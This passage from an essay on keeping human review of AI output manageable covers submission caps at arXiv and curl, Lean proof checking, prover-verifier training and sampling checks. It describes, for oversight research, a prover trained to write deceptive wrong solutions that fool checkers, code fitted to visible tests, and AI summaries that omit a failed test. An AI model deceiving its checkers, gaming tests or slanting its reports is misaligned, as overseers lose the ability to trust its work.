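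Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having them do some of the work without AI. Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose that independent auditors ask staff to explain a piece of AI-assisted research without AI help. If nobody on the team understood it well enough, work that depends on it would stop until someone did. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision, but nobody has yet tested the audits at an AI company.

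All this practice takes time from review. A team with 80 hours of review a week that spends a tenth of them on unaided work and planted faults has 72 left for the real queue. Managers will be tempted to cut the eight hours of practice first, because the backlog grows immediately, while the loss of skill may not show for years. Junior staff probably need more than a tenth, since they are still learning the skills that senior reviewers only need to maintain.

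## Should the AI produce less, or work that is easier to check?

A good reading order makes better use of reviewers' time, but the backlog still grows if output grows. The principal can also let less work into review or require work that takes less time to check.

### The case for a limit

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes a detailed case for limits. It covers institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals, where mistakes can do serious harm and no machine can establish whether a submission is right. Naito argues that if submissions there keep needing more hours than reviewers have, review becomes rubber-stamping. The paper cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

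Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Better AI may not help either. If applications triple while the error rate halves, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Naito's design first estimates how much work a submission will cause. It counts things such as pages, claims and references, divides each count by the usual figure for the field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results to get a score. In the simplest version, a patent application with twice the usual claims and three times the usual pages scores 6. The design then caps reviewers' total hours, say at 100 a week, and unfinished work waits.

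Finally, submitters who exceed the score threshold or their personal allowance must spend some of their own time on each extra submission. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that checks identity, for two hours if the submission is at the threshold and 16 hours if it is at eight times the threshold. Naito doesn't recommend this version, which would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away. The example shows that an institution can discourage bulk submission without charging a fee, which would favor the rich, although the rich could still hire people to wait.

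The design does not screen submissions for quality. Naito leaves screening out because an AI screener can be wrong and a human screener uses up the hours that the cap protects. The drawback is that the cap keeps out good work as readily as bad.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Naito assumes that load grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Submissions to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, fit the first assumption. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that they rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year until 2024 and 40% a year since then, compared with 10% to 27% in Naito's main scenarios.

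The second assumption is weaker, because AI reviewers can add capacity as fast as AI authors add work. Naito replies that an accountable person must then verify the AI reviewers. But this work need not grow with volume, because a random sample of 300 verdicts gives about as precise an estimate of the reviewers' error rate whether it is drawn from ten thousand verdicts or ten million. Sampling can't rule out a single disastrous verdict, so Naito's argument is strongest where one mistake is intolerable.

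The score is the least reliable part of the design. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A language model can now rewrite a document to suit almost any such rule. In Naito's simulations, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but in most runs it lost this advantage if the score's effect faded within about six years. These figures depend on assumed ranges of values because nobody has tried the design.

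A plain limit on the number of submissions looks more durable. When the work per submission didn't grow, the limit alone kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. But such a limit encourages people to put more into each submission, which single-subject rules try to prevent.

### Two papers a month

In 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. Gault (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. From 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors was taking up so much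 of the volunteer moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies to each submitter rather than to the total, so about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could reach that number. The cap may have slowed the growth or removed some of the worst papers, but a single month's total isn't enough to tell.

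The limit also holds back good work. Avasthi (2026), a biologist, describes a lab that finishes three papers after two years and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Meanwhile, a business that sells fake papers can have a different person submit each one, because the rule doesn't count co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do the same. Both wrote within two days of the announcement, so these are predictions, not measurements of how much good work has been delayed. They suggest that the rule will be hardest on productive people who work alone or in small groups.

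### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data, installed on billions of devices and maintained by a small team. It used to pay for reports of security holes, but AI tools made it easy to send plausible reports of holes that didn't exist. The project ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

By April the false reports had almost disappeared, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, roughly the share before AI reports became common. Ending the payments may have discouraged people gambling on a reward, but AI tools also improved, so the effect of ending them is unclear. The workload grew because a real vulnerability needs a repair and a public warning as well as an assessment.

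The team then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from holders of paid support contracts (LWN, *Stenberg: curl summer of bliss*). Two months later, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team was moving a release forward by a few weeks to fix 22 holes. One was the first high-severity hole since 2023, and Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026 credits Anthropic with finding it. If a researcher without a support contract had found it in early July, the report would have waited a month, and attackers with similar tools could have found the same hole. Refusing reports gave the maintainers a rest, but it left the faults unfixed and curl's users bearing the risk.

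The team's later rules are better aimed. Since 26 October it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of earlier submissions were below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can read the public reports too, but reports of dangerous vulnerabilities stay private. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg, weekly email, 24 October 2026).

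A limit on how many changes a contributor can have open at once ties the rate of submission to the speed of review, whereas a monthly allowance stays the same however far behind the reviewers are. If reviewers take four days over each change, a contributor limited to two open changes can submit one every two days on average. If reviewers take eight days, the contributor can submit one every four.

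### Who pays for a limit?

A company can limit its own AI agents much more easily than arXiv can limit strangers, because it knows how many agents it is running. It should set one limit for the whole group, because with a limit of two open changes per agent, the 64 copies of Claude that worked on Bun could have had 128 changes waiting for review at once.

Competition is the harder problem. Suppose a company would lose 10 in sales by limiting its AI's output to what reviewers can read, and the limit would prevent faults that cost the company 4 and its customers 20. The limit would save 24 overall at a cost of 10, but the company would end up 6 worse off, and a rival without a limit would pick up the sales. If all the rivals shared the limit, it would cost each of them less, because customers couldn't switch to a faster competitor. Making companies pay for their customers' losses would also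 give them more reason to set a limit. Naito sees a similar difficulty for public institutions, since patent applicants may move to countries that set no limits.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The other approach is to ask for work that takes less time to check. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with programs that reproduce the problems and, in many cases, a suggested fix (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Running such a program can quickly show that something is wrong, but the maintainers still had to decide which faults were dangerous. By 14 November they had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs.

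Mathematics allows a much more complete check. In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a precise language, and a small core program tests whether every step follows by fixed rules. Even if the proof runs to a million lines, people need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. They also need to confirm that the author added no assumptions, which they can do from a list that Lean can produce.

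Reading those few lines takes care. Suppose a bank wants proof that withdrawals can never take an account below zero, and an AI writes this statement:

for all natural numbers *b* (the balance) and *w* (the withdrawal), *b* − *w* ≥ 0.

Lean accepts a one-line proof. But natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 30 − 50 equals 0. The proof is correct, yet the bank's software may still let a customer with £30 withdraw £50. A reviewer who knows this rule would notice the problem at once, but others could reread the line and still approve it. Zhang and colleagues mention the same gap in methods that translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, where the formal theorem may not match the original claim.

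One remedy is to test the definitions on cases with known answers. The bank could ask for a proof that withdrawing £50 from £30 leaves −£20, and the proof would fail, exposing the mistake. Mathematicians who finished translating a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's into Lean in 2022 included such examples so that others could see that the definitions behaved as expected.

OpenAI's releases in October 2026 show how much reading a proof checker can save. On 6 October the company published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and the company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Mathematicians stated the conjecture in 1991, so they can compare the Lean statement with a familiar one. Reviewers would have to read a theorem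 much more carefully if it were about concepts the AI had defined itself.

Suppose a release contains 300 results, and a referee needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof but only two to check a formal statement whose proof Lean has verified. Using Lean would cut the referees' work from 12,000 hours to 600. Some leading mathematicians already trusted such checks before AI wrote proofs. In 2020, Scholze asked for a Lean version of his proof because he wasn't completely sure it was right.

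Even with Lean, people who know the subject well still have to judge whether a result is interesting, explain why it is true, and judge whether the formal statement means what it should. If AI proofs discourage young mathematicians from staying in the field, fewer people will be able to do this work.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Most output has no formal statement to prove, so researchers have tried to train models to write answers that people can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school-level mathematics problems with known answers were right. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a "deceptive" role for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people with little time became better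 at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

Clear writing is therefore useful only if the model is trying to be right. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In their own simulations, a second model questioned the first model's answers, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

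In later work on "self-proving" models by Noga Amit and colleagues, a model has to prove each answer correct to a fixed checking program. They tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. A model that gives 6 as the answer for 48 and 18 can add that 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. Any number that divides both 18 and 48 must also divide 3 × 18 − 48, so none can be larger than 6. A reader only needs to confirm that the equation is correct and that 6 divides both numbers. A wrong answer would fail this check, however persuasively it was written.

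When a full check would take too long, a few random checks may be enough, depending on how many of the possible checks would reveal a fault. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random finds the conflict 1% of the time. Someone checking the product of two large tables of numbers can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so ten tests, each with a new random column, will all miss the error less than one time in a thousand. Most programs and reports are more like the schedule, with faults that show only in one place.

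### Reading the tests instead of the code

Automated tests let people read a list of requirements instead of a program. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, but a passed test covers only the cases it ran and the properties it checked. For example, if a test of a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

People should therefore write the most important tests themselves, or at least read them, before the AI writes the code. They can also hide some tests from the AI so that it can't fit the program to them. The Bun translation had existing tests, but a new program has none, and deciding what it should do may take longer than writing it.

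### What a summary leaves out

The AI-written reports sent to curl are often hundreds of lines long. Stenberg says in his October post "ignore the slop" that a good report starts with a short explanation from a person. A summary can save a lot of reading, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss whatever its writer chose to leave out.

Suppose an AI summarises its own 600-paragraph safety report in one page. Every sentence in the summary may be true even if the summary leaves out the paragraph about a failed test. Checking each sentence against the report would find false statements but not that omission. To find omissions, the reader has to start from the report, choosing paragraphs at random after the summary is finished and checking whether the summary covers what matters in each.

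If 30 of the 600 paragraphs contain something important that the summary omits, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only one paragraph does, the chance is 5%. Sampling can show that a summariser is careless or slanted, but it probably won't catch a single crucial omission. To catch one, the principal can list in advance what every summary must report, such as failed tests and new permissions, and ask a second reviewer to search the full text for the most serious omission. The same precautions would apply to Bowkis and colleagues' proposal to condense a body of research into a few studies.

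### What still needs judgement

Each of these methods settles a narrow question and leaves a broader one to people.

| Output | What a machine can check | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the statement and definitions mean what they should |
| Translation of a well-tested program | Whether it passes the old tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
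| Security report with a reproducing program | Whether the fault occurs | How serious it is and how to repair it |
| New program | Whether it meets the written requirements | Whether the requirements are complete |
| Research report | Calculations, quotations and data | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Argument that an AI system is safe | Calculations and some test results | Nearly everything else |

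A tight limit on the volume of formal proofs and well-tested translations would mostly waste useful work, because people need to read only a small part of each item. But reviewers must think through all of the reasoning in research reports and safety arguments, whatever the format, so the principal should accept only as many of these as they can examine properly. If that is ten a month, the AI can spend the rest of its computing time looking for faults in those ten.
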